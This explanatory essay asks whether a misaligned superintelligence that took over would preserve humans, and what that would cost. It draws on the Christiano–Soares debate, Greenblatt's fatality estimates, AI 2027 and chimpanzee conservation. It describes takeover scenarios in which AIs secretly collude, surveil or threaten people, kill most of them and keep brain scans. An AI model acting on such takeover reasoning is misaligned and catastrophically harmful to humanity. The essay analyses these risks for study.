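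Raw images also take up much more space than the information in them requires. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks them 128-fold without spoiling later reconstruction of the neurons, and *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* (2025) describes work towards a much larger reduction. A bare list of connections would be smaller still. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so recording which two neurons a synapse joins, and how strongly, takes about 80 bits, or 10 bytes. The brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, so the list would fill 1 to 10 petabytes. Nobody knows whether this list would be enough to reproduce a person.

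A map of a dead brain also leaves out how the brain behaved when it was alive. Present methods destroy the tissue they map, and the images contain little information about the molecules that determine how strongly a neuron responds. Researchers therefore need recordings from the living brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers also don't know how to infer a brain's activity from its structure alone. A superintelligence might work out how. If it didn't, it would need living people while it compiled the catalogue, though not necessarily afterwards.

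### How an AI would know what it had missed

A cataloguer can estimate how much is missing from a catalogue without knowing the full number of things to find. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations so far, and n₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once.

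In a hypothetical region of a million people, five large languages have 190,000 speakers each, and a hundred small ones have 500 each. The AI picks people at random and notes their first language. The table shows what it would find on average.

| People sampled | Small languages missed | Small languages heard once | Good–Turing estimate | True chance that the next speaker's language is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
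| 1,000 | 61 | 30 | 3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | Fewer than 1 | 3.4 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The estimate works because each person in the sample can be compared with the others. For 30 of the 1,000 people, none of the other 999 speaks the same language, so about 3 per cent of speakers have a language that a sample of this size would miss.

After 1,000 interviews, the AI has recorded the languages spoken by 97 per cent of the population but has missed 61 of the 105 languages. Common languages turn up early in the interviews, so nearly all the missing ones are rare. If some had only one speaker left, the AI would have to interview everyone to be sure of finding them.

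Gene variants, the places where people's DNA differs, follow the same pattern. A new mutation starts in a single person, and most never spread far, so there are always many variants with only a few carriers. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports 19.7 million variants in the protein-coding DNA of 396,848 UK Biobank participants. About three-quarters of them appeared five times or fewer in the whole group. Sequencing more people would turn up many new variants, nearly all of them rare.

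The estimate assumes that the AI samples at random, which real cataloguers seldom do. *The average individual genome*, a survey of nearly a million genomes, notes that UK Biobank recruited people aged 37 to 73 by invitation. In the study of coding variants, 95 per cent of participants were genetically similar to a European reference group. A Good–Turing estimate from this sample would give the probability that the next British volunteer had a new variant, but would be a poor guide to the next person in Papua New Guinea.

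An AI in control of the world could avoid the sampling problem by sequencing everybody. Apart from errors, it would then find new variants only when new mutations arose.

### The stock and the flow

The AI could copy whatever it could record about people at one moment, and it would need to do so only once. But people would keep producing new information, through what they say, do and pass on to their children, only as long as they survived.

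The genetic part of the flow is very small. A child's genome is a reshuffling of DNA that the parents already had, plus a few new mutations. An AI that had sequenced the parents would need to record only those mutations and the places where the reshuffling switched from one grandparent's DNA to the other's, of which there are about 70. *Evidence for a transgenerational mutational signature from ionizing radiation exposure in humans* gives averages of about 65 to 73 new mutations per child in three groups of families. Each of these roughly 140 items takes about 35 bits to describe, so a new genome adds some 600 bytes. With 130 million births a year, the flow is about 80 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. The stock of genomes, stored in full, is more than 100 million times as large.

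A small amount of new genetic information could still be valuable, since a mutation that takes 35 bits to record might reveal something about the immune system that no existing genome could. Culture is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how much of next year's songs and arguments will be new in a way that matters to an AI. But the comparison shows that an AI interested mainly in human genetics could get most of what it wanted without waiting for another generation.

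For an AI that cares only about studying people, keeping a living population is worthwhile if:

value of the new information each year > yearly upkeep

Study would give the AI a reason to keep people alive only if the information were worth more than their upkeep, including the land and energy the AI could use for something else, and if it could not get the information elsewhere with fewer resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a living population yields 100 units of value a year and takes 60 to maintain. With no alternative, the population is worth keeping, for a net gain of 40. If emulations of the same people would yield 90 units and take 5 to run, their net gain would be 85. Keeping the living people as well would then add at most 10 units of value, for 60 of upkeep.

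Even with a complete set of copies, an AI would have one reason to keep living people, because it could use the copies to answer only the questions it had prepared for. If it had stored images of every brain and later needed to know about certain molecules on the surface of neurons, the images would be of little use, but it could measure a living population again. Revkin raised a similar point about ecosystems. When the chatbot Gemini suggested that an AI might work out the rules of biology and then run simulations instead, he asked whether it could be confident of modelling soils, the deep sea and animal communication, which humans barely understand. The AI could freeze tissue samples to guard against some of these gaps, but the samples would not show how people would behave in a situation that nobody had yet met.

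### Whether a model could replace human society

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out where it leads than to let it run. Compound interest is reducible, because a formula gives the balance after a hundred years without calculating the balance for each year before it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea, studied rows of black and white cells that change according to simple fixed rules, and for some of these rules nobody has found a shortcut.

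The forum post *AI Needs Us?* argues that human society is probably irreducible too, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to keep people and watch them. It also argues from chaos theory, using the example of balls on a pool table. The first few collisions are easy to predict, but predicting the ninth requires accounting for the gravitational pull of someone standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe. If a few balls are this unpredictable, the post argues, an AI has little hope of calculating what billions of people will do.

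Irreducibility rules out a formula that would predict human history without computing every step, but it doesn't rule out a sufficiently detailed emulation. With present technology, though, human history unfolds much faster than a computer could emulate it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, which ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. Even with heavily simplified neurons, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so a year of one person's life would have taken at least 65 years to compute. The case for replacing people with emulations therefore relies on a superintelligence having better computers, which it presumably would.

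Even an excellent emulation of the world would soon diverge from the real one, because no scan is perfect and small errors grow in a chaotic system. Whether that matters depends on what the AI wants to know. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next July, but they know roughly how often it rains there in July. Similarly, an AI that wanted to know how languages split, or what starts revolutions, might learn more from a thousand approximate histories than from a single real one. Only an AI that wanted to know what these particular people and their descendants would do would need to keep them alive. The practical arguments for studying humans, such as preparing to meet aliens, don't require that knowledge.

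*AI Needs Us?* considers the objection that an approximate model may be good enough, and accepts it for routine purposes. It replies that a minor invention or a shift in culture could lead society to a state that a coarse model would never reach. This reply has some merit, because a model can fit all the available data and still be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues note that very different settings of a simulated brain can produce similar activity, so a match doesn't show that the simulation works as a brain does. They also describe a model trained on recordings of about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish. In a situation absent from its training, it was better at predicting the next moment than later ones. The model was trained on less than two hours of data, so it is weak evidence about the limits of a superintelligence, but it illustrates how errors can stay hidden until conditions change.

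One commenter on the post argued that an AI would need real humans to calibrate its simulations and check their accuracy, which it could not do if everyone were dead. The AI could instead do what the zebrafish researchers did and hold back part of its data as a test. It might build a model from records up to 1950 and see whether the model produced anything like the following decades. That would not test the model on new conditions, for which living people would be better. But a few thousand people in a reserve might be enough for checking, and the commenter thought the AI would need no humans at all once the calibration had succeeded. The discussion also suggested that an AI might experiment on living people, using thousands of planets whose inhabitants lived ordinary lives under a partly artificial sky. An AI running such experiments would need human beings, but it could breed them from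 stored genomes.

Irreducibility also doesn't make a process worth watching. Another commenter observed that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so by the post's logic an AI that loved knowledge would take people apart to build bigger computers. The post's author replied that an AI would prefer more complex subjects, such as humanity. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the AI values, and the theory of computation doesn't support it.

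### Predictions that an AI would keep only records

Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten post about xAI, doubted that leaving human society intact would be an efficient way to study it. An AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and run simulations from then on. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would go through four stages:

1. It scans every human, then vaporises the originals, which are unnecessary and in the way.
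2. It uses the scans to run many crude simulations, and perhaps a few detailed ones, to learn the general principles of intelligent life.
3. It simulates a trillion other beings that resemble intelligent life, to see whether their minds settle into interesting patterns.
4. It loses interest in all of this and takes the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

Alexander was partly joking, and his fourth stage ends with a congress of AIs cancelling the accelerator, but he seriously claims that crude simulations would do. He compares them to the residents of the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. Such a model could be used to study roads but not grief, although an AI that wanted only general principles, as Alexander supposes, might never need to study grief.

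In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to kill people without keeping anything. They allow that an AI might care about its own history, but think it would then be more likely to keep "our brains in amber", or a digital file of how our atoms were arranged, than to keep us alive and well. They also mention more exotic outcomes in which the AI occasionally runs emulations of people in a controlled setting.

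The most detailed version is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a race between American and Chinese AI developers. In one of its two endings, the race continues, and misaligned AIs from both countries secretly cooperate to design a successor, which fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 the remaining people are in its way, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". In a footnote, *AI 2027* tentatively suggests that, because of the scans, arguably only a few people actually died. The brain scans and genomes end up in a memory bank as the only remains of the earlier world.

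The AI in this ending keeps some living creatures that resemble humans, engineered to be as different from people as corgis are from wolves. They sit in imitation offices and approve of everything it does. It made them because their approval satisfies one of its drives, not for research, for which it keeps the scans. The scenario doesn't explain how the scans would work. By present methods, the robots would arrive too late to record brain activity, though they could still map the dead brains. An AI that had stored years of conversations with the same people might be able to fill in some of the missing information.

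These forecasts are informed speculation, and they are less independent than they look because Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. They also share the assumption that the AI has a better use for the space people occupy. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people because they are in its way, and its curiosity affects only what it does with the bodies. It would presumably have killed them even if it had no interest in studying them.

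### Mind crime

If an emulation has experiences, an AI could harm people by studying their records. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". A superintelligence trying to understand human psychology might create huge numbers of conscious simulations, experiment on them, and delete them once it had its results, much as laboratories kill rats at the end of an experiment. This could all happen inside a computer, unseen by anyone outside.

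The danger comes from the need for accuracy. *AI Needs Us?* quotes a passage from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* about a civilisation whose simulations sometimes have to model each individual in detail to give useful answers. To behave realistically, the simulated people have to hope, suffer and care as real people do. The narrator concludes that the civilisation has created life, and that switching off the simulation when it has served its purpose amounts to genocide.

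Whether studying a computer model of a person could harm it depends on what makes a mind conscious. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It might copy her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. Many philosophers think that anything with the right internal causes would be conscious, whatever it is made of. Others hold that consciousness depends on the biology of a living brain, so an emulation would have no experiences, just as a simulated storm has no water. On the first view, an emulation could be a victim, while a *SimCity* resident almost certainly couldn't.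 An AI that cared about this would face an awkward choice, because the models most likely to give reliable answers about people are also the most likely to be people themselves.

*AI Needs Us?* treats the possible harm to simulated people as a further reason for an AI to study living humans rather than simulations. But this would matter only to an AI that already objected to harming simulated people, and such an AI would probably have objected to killing the real ones. Alexander didn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, but he thought a merely curious AI wouldn't care.

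Mind crime also changes how the three forms of preservation compare. A stored record that nobody runs harms no one further, but it lets the AI, or whoever obtains the files later, create conscious people for any purpose. These victims could far outnumber the people who ever lived in a reserve. An AI that wanted to know how a town of 10,000 responds to famine could run the same town a thousand times with slightly different harvests. If the emulations were conscious, it would have put ten million people through a famine.

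## What preservation would cost and how likely people think it is

An AI that wanted to study people, or simply liked having them around, would have to give up some resources to keep them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in 2023 that killing everyone would increase a superintelligence's resources by only about one part in a billion, or even one part in a trillion. If so, a very slight preference for keeping people could save them. Christiano's critics mostly accept that an AI would give up little by preserving people, but they doubt that it would give up even that much.

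### Soares and Christiano

Christiano gave his estimate in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a LessWrong post by Nate Soares about why an AI indifferent to people would kill them. Soares argued that living things contain energy the AI could use. The Sun contains far more, but the AI could take both, so it would harvest the biosphere as long as it got out more energy than it put in. Even if it left people's bodies alone, they would die because it would surround the Sun with solar collectors and the Earth would freeze. Soares also thought that people, having just built one superintelligence, might build another that could threaten the first.

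Christiano objected that Soares hadn't said how much the AI would gain. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and most societies would spend more than that to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences were as messy as human ones, some of them would probably concern the civilisation that created it. Whether those preferences were for or against people's survival, they would matter more than the tiny gain in resources. Even weak curiosity about people would count as one of them.

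Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that didn't care about people at all. He expects such an AI because he thinks making one care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano found this overconfident. In a related exchange, he noted that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the interests of weaker creatures, although evolution was not designed to make them kind. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to examine. One example can't show how common such concern is, but it is evidence against being nearly certain that an AI would have a million times less of it.

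### The cost in sunlight and materials

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could keep the Earth alive by letting through the sunlight that normally reaches it. The Earth's size and distance from the Sun determine what share of the Sun's output this would take.

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled a distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth catches the light that falls on a disc with the Earth's own radius, R, and that disc has an area of πR². Dividing the second area by the first gives the Earth's share:

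share = πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and it orbits about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun:

share = (4.1 × 10¹³) / (9.0 × 10²²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth therefore receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, which is the least the AI could give up. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so a hole in a shell of collectors close to the Sun would also let out a lot of light that misses the Earth. The AI would need more collectors further out to catch that light.

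People could survive on much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 200,000 times as much. Most of it warms the oceans and the land or feeds other living things, and an AI that kept people in shelters and manufactured their food could do without nearly all of it. The shelters wouldn't need much material either. A thousand cubic kilometres of rock and metal, about a billionth of the Earth's volume, would provide 125 cubic metres for each person.

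These shares apply to an AI that controls only the solar system. If it also controlled other stars, the sunlight reaching Earth would be a far smaller share of its energy, and the main drawback of preserving people would be the delay.

### The cost of delay

A superintelligence trying to expand quickly would start by building factories on Earth. Their waste heat and pollution could make the planet uninhabitable, and Christiano thinks this is a more plausible way for people to die than a shell around the Sun. To avoid this, the AI would have to slow down, which he guessed would delay its expansion by about a month.

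A month's delay matters because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can get to fewer of them. If we assume, as a rough figure, that everything within its reach would slip away over ten billion years, then by waiting a month the AI would lose about one part in 120 billion of what it could have had, which is within Christiano's range.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made similar guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion that followed. His guesses vary with what the AI keeps.

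| What the AI keeps | What it has to do | Greenblatt's guess at the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Hold back the most damaging industry, or build in space instead | Less than a billionth of its resources; probably less than a year's delay |
| Living people in shelters | House everyone before the environment fails | Less than for a habitable Earth; probably less than a month's delay |
| Emulations only | Scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth of its resources, or less |

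The gap between the last two rows may be small, because the AI has to round people up whether it means to house them or to scan them. Greenblatt thinks the resulting delay accounts for most of what the AI would lose in either case. Once it had accepted the delay, it could let people have a whole star and lose little more.

An AI would give up little by preserving humanity only if it were patient. If it valued outcomes half as much for each year they were delayed, a month's delay would lose it almost 6 per cent of everything it valued. Greenblatt thinks that an AI this impatient would be less likely to take over, because it would care less about distant rewards and be more willing to make a deal with people.

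Competition could make even a short delay a serious disadvantage. If several AIs are racing to claim the same territory, arriving a few days earlier can give one of them a much larger share, so an AI that stopped to build shelters might lose to one that didn't. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid the race by all agreeing to wait, if they could trust each other.

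### The risk that humans build a rival

Soares described the danger that surviving humans might build a second superintelligence. Solar collectors and factories would not protect an AI from this. He thought taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every attempt, especially when they were trying to evade the watchers.

Christiano replied that a powerful AI could reduce the danger to almost nothing using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant calculated that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. The AI would already have built such guards for other purposes and would only need more copies.

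The answer is convincing for an AI that has already taken over. While an AI is still taking over, it may have no guards to spare, and people may still have armies and data centres. Killing most people might then be safest, even for an AI that would have liked to keep them. Christiano accepts this, and adds that a weak AI might have to threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. A living reserve is therefore much easier to keep for an AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful before it meets any resistance, and such an AI might assign several guards to each person in it.

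### Whether an AI would pay

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light with the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault had about $170 billion, so that share would be $77. He could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would do it only if he wanted to.

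Yudkowsky was answering people who claim that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The comparison refutes that claim, but not Christiano's argument that an AI might well want people to survive at least a little. If it did, the price would matter a great deal, because an AI with a weak preference would pay $77 but not $77 billion.

Yudkowsky also considers whether people could pay for the sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade cuts the work needed from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. Yudkowsky thinks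 it would be odd if humans could make more from the Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could.

### Caring slightly and spending slightly

Christiano's argument assumes that an AI that cares a little about people would spend a little on them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that this doesn't follow, because someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than buying an apple one time in a hundred.

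Two simple formulas show when the objection holds. An AI has resources W, spends an amount h of them on people, and cares about people with a weight a, which is one billionth. In the first formula, each unit of resources is worth as much as the one before:

value = (W − h) + a × h

Moving a unit from the AI's other projects to people loses 1 and gains a billionth, so the AI spends nothing on people. In the second formula, returns diminish, so the first units spent on anything matter most:

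value = (1 − a) × log(W − h) + a × log(h)

This is greatest when h = aW, so the AI spends exactly a billionth of its resources on people. By Greenblatt's estimate, that would probably be enough to keep the Earth habitable. Two AIs that care about people with the same weight can therefore make opposite decisions.

Greenblatt replied that he wasn't relying on diminishing returns. He said an AI might object to killing people who already exist, even if it had other uses for the matter they are made of. He thinks most people, even those who try to do the most good overall, would refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The reader thought AIs were unlikely to share this human reluctance.

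An AI's objection to killing people would also have to be strong enough to outweigh what it gives up by sparing them. Another reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use for its own projects. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But a galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion stars, so the AI would kill everyone if sparing them meant reaching even one fewer galaxy. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might well be a whole galaxy, so an AI that cares about the number of stars it gets, rather than its share of the total, could refuse to give up even that much.

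### Whether the AI would keep people as they are

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would benefit even if an AI acted on a slight preference for them. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that the AI's other preferences would distort this one. They compare the AI to the many people who want to preserve wild places but, with enough power, might well remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that parasites eat alive. An AI with something like a conservationist's instinct might preserve "a version of humanity that it has edited to be more palatable to it".

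Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could care about free people getting what they want and still interpret that in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as examples, not predictions, and don't expect an AI to care even this much about what people want.

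Christiano thinks this understates how common this kind of concern is. When people try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they usually try something else. An AI that cared about people's wishes could simply ask them, and they would say they didn't want to be killed or rebuilt. Soares replied that people might accept a series of small changes that led to a result they would never have agreed to. But the exchange shifted his view slightly. He now thought there was plausibly at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure where his estimate would settle.

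An AI that kept people for research would have a reason not to alter them, but it would weigh that reason against all its other preferences.

### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them if someone else would pay for them. In a story by Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, an AI sells the record of Earth to aliens. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares called it plausible that an AI would sell stored brains to aliens, though he thought this was beside the point for most people who ask why an AI would kill them. Another participant asked why aliens would want to keep humans in a zoo if the AI didn't, and suggested that there may be many alien civilisations and only one would need to be interested in buying.

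What the AI kept would depend on the cost of keeping it and on what buyers wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI sees a 1 in 10 million chance of meeting a civilisation that would pay a thousandth of the AI's total resources for humanity. The expected payment is one ten-billionth of its resources. If emulations or brain scans cost a trillionth, the expected payment is 100 times the cost, and they are well worth keeping. If a habitable Earth costs a billionth, the expected payment covers only a tenth of the cost, and it isn't worth keeping. The AI would preserve living people only if it expected buyers to insist on them and to pay enough more to cover the extra cost. Some buyers might care about the people and demand that they live well. Others might be curious about an extinct species and prefer a copy frozen at the moment of contact, before captivity had changed it.

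People could try to influence the buyers. The forum post *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a message asking other civilisations to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well. A misaligned AI would then have a practical reason to give people decent lives. The plan requires that aliens exist, receive the message and agree to it, and that the AI expects to meet them. But the message might have some effect even if no aliens received it, because it could become part of the AI's training data.

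Some writers think agents could trade even if they never met or exchanged a signal. Suppose another civilisation, somewhere in a very large universe, has kept control of its AIs and wants people elsewhere to survive. It could run simulations of AIs that believe they have just taken over a planet, and reward those that spare the inhabitants. A real AI that had just taken over might then spare people in case it was in one of the simulations. Two agents might also each do what the other wanted because each could work out that the other was reasoning in the same way. Christiano thinks such arguments are quite strong when the AI has so little at stake. Soares thinks they are confused, and doubts that enough distant civilisations would spend their resources on humanity when they could care about so many other things.

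### The stated probabilities

Several people in this debate have given numerical estimates of what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. These estimates are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover and there is no data on how often people survive one. Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The estimates also differ in what they count as death.

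| Estimate | If misaligned AIs take over | Do stored brains count as survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions of people die | He does not say |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | A 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, which he later cut to about 20% | Yes, if the AI later revives the people |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | On average, about 50% of people die; a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years | Only if the AI runs them, and the people consent or would accept it on reflection |
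| John Clark Levin, 2026 | On average, about 89% of people die | He does not say |

Under either of Greenblatt's definitions, people are dead if the AI stores scans of their brains but never runs them. In his 2025 notes, he also counts it as death if the AI emulates someone against their settled wishes, or rewires a person's brain to make them approve of everything the AI does. Soares, whose standard for survival is stricter, would call it death if the AI destroyed people's bodies and kept their brain scans, even if aliens revived them later.

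Greenblatt reached his 2025 figures in four steps:

1. He gave an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He thought that such a motive would fail about one time in five, for instance because of impatience or competition. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that it exists and is enough to protect people from industrial growth.
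2. After some adjustments, including one for AIs that care a good deal about people, he put the chance that industrial growth causes extinction at 15 per cent.
3. He added about 4 per cent for AIs that actively want to kill people and about 5 per cent for killing during the takeover itself, which brings the chance of extinction to about 25 per cent.
4. If humanity survives, he expected about 35 per cent of people to die anyway. That adds another 25 per cent or so to the average, for a total of about 50.

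Greenblatt's result depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent in the first step. The reader who imagined the AI that counts stars accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That would lower Greenblatt's 70 per cent to about 10. In later discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25 per cent to 35.

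Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects either very few deaths or near-total extermination. If the oceans were about to boil, he argues, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or decide to eliminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies hold off disaster until they fail, and then deaths rise rapidly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

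Overall, he gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of "a tiny fraction of humans kept alive in zoo-like conditions". The 63 per cent evidently consists mostly of futures without a takeover. If the other 37 per cent are the takeovers, and half of humanity dies in the middle group, the average share of people killed in a takeover is the 89 per cent he gives.

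The comparison with airliners works best for an AI that kills people by accident or in a fight. A crash has no purpose, but an AI that wanted research subjects would choose how many people to keep. It might kill nearly everyone and leave a few thousand alive. Levin counts that outcome and extinction together in his 29 per cent, so his figures don't show how likely he thinks it is.

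## What the conservation of animals shows

Christiano cited human concern for weaker creatures as evidence that an AI might spare people. The chimpanzee is the usual test of that concern. It is one of humanity's two closest living relatives, scientists have studied it in the wild since 1960, and humans could easily exterminate it. Two well-known figures in AI have compared humanity's future to that of chimpanzees and reached opposite conclusions.

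When Patel brought up chimpanzees as an objection on Cheeky Pint, Musk used the comparison to reassure, replying that humans have "made protected zones for chimpanzees" and have chosen not to exterminate them. Patel asked whether that was the best people could hope for. Musk thought they could hope for more, because Grok would care about expanding human civilisation. He suggested that a good future would look like the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people live in abundance alongside far more capable AIs.

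Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, warned in September 2026 that humanity could lose its habitat and become a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'*, 2026). The headline presents this as a firm prediction, but the article's summary describes it only as a possibility.

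Musk had once drawn the same lesson as Kokotajlo, in an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. He said that humans pushed other primates into very small habitats after becoming much smarter than them. Some apes ended up in zoos, he said, and even the jungles where the rest lived were "sort of like big cages". He called this one possible outcome for people.

### Chimpanzees in the wild

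Africa once had between one and two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000, according to Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. They also report a forecast that the number will fall by more than half over the next 75 years. If the human population shrank in the same proportion as chimpanzees already have, at most 1.9 to 3.8 billion people would remain.

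These totals are uncertain because chimpanzees are hard to see in thick forest. Each builds a nest to sleep in almost every night, so surveyors walk set routes, count the nests and estimate how many animals made them. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of the diseases that apes catch from people, gives a much lower total of 172,000 to 300,000 and reports that the species has died out in four of the 25 countries where it used to live.

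Western chimpanzees, one of four subspecies, have declined especially fast. Hjalmar Kühl of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology led the main study, *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%* (2017), which compared nest counts from two years at each of 20 sites. The table lists its result with figures for Gabon from Maisels (2016), *Pan troglodytes ssp troglodytes*, and for two parts of Tanzania from *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* and eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era*.

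| Population | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Western chimpanzees | 1990–2014 | Down 80% |
| Chimpanzees and gorillas in Gabon | 1983–2000 | Down by half |
| Chimpanzees in Greater Mahale, Tanzania | Ten years of surveys | Down 2.4% a year |
| Chimpanzees in Gombe National Park, Tanzania | 1960–2024 | From about 150 to about 77 |

The Greater Mahale study adds that surveys of great apes elsewhere have found declines of 2 to 7 per cent a year. A population halves in 34 years at the lower rate and in less than ten at the higher. A later, higher estimate of the number of western chimpanzees probably reflects a more complete survey rather than a recovery. Kühl's team worked from an estimate of 35,000, whereas climatechange.ie's *Sweeping census provides new population estimate for western chimpanzees* gives 52,800.

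Chimpanzees are declining mainly because of poaching, disease and the loss of forest to farms, mines, logging and roads. Few of the people responsible want chimpanzees to die out. Mongabay's *10 year plan hopes to give western chimpanzees a fighting chance* (2020) reports that West Africa's growing human population needs more farmland and development, and that much of the remaining habitat is where people want to build or plant.

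The protected zones Musk mentions do exist, but Wessling and colleagues report that national protected areas cover only 17 per cent of the western chimpanzee's range. Most western chimpanzees live outside them, on land that nobody has yet used for anything else. Musk's remark that "we've chosen" not to exterminate chimpanzees is also misleading, because humanity never decided this collectively. Some governments created parks, while millions of people cleared land for their own reasons. The record so far fits Kokotajlo's warning better than Musk's reassurance, although most chimpanzees still live outside both zoos and reserves.

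### Whether being studied helped

Scientific interest did not prevent the decline of western chimpanzees. Wessling and colleagues found that this subspecies is at the greatest risk of extinction, even though scientists have studied its behaviour more intensively than that of almost any other wild chimpanzees. Western chimpanzees also make up the largest share of chimpanzees in captivity. Research did not cause the decline, which is mostly due to changes in land use.

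Gombe shows on a small scale that animals can decline even while people study and protect them. Jane Goodall began her research there in 1960 and discovered that chimpanzees make tools, which many scientists had thought only humans did. The chimpanzees have had a national park, worldwide fame and more than sixty years of close observation, but their number has still fallen by nearly half. The park covers only 33.6 square kilometres, and farms and settlements surround it. Disease caused more than half of the recorded deaths, and fights between chimpanzee communities caused about a fifth. One community has almost disappeared, partly because a virus related to HIV spread through it in the 1990s.

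Close study can endanger animals. Chimpanzees, for example, can catch respiratory infections from scientists, who have to get near them to observe them. An AI's instruments might also disturb the people it studied, though not by spreading colds.

Protection can work when someone keeps paying for it. Oneindia's *Survey finds drastic decline in endangered chimpanzees in West Africa* (2008) reports that surveyors in Côte d'Ivoire found 90 per cent fewer nests than in the previous national survey, and no sign of chimpanzees in forests with little protection. The last refuge was Taï National Park. Christophe Boesch, one of the survey's leaders, concluded that chimpanzees could survive rapid human population growth in parks with constant funding. He had studied the Taï chimpanzees since 1979, so they did survive in a place where they were being studied, but he attributed their survival to the funding.

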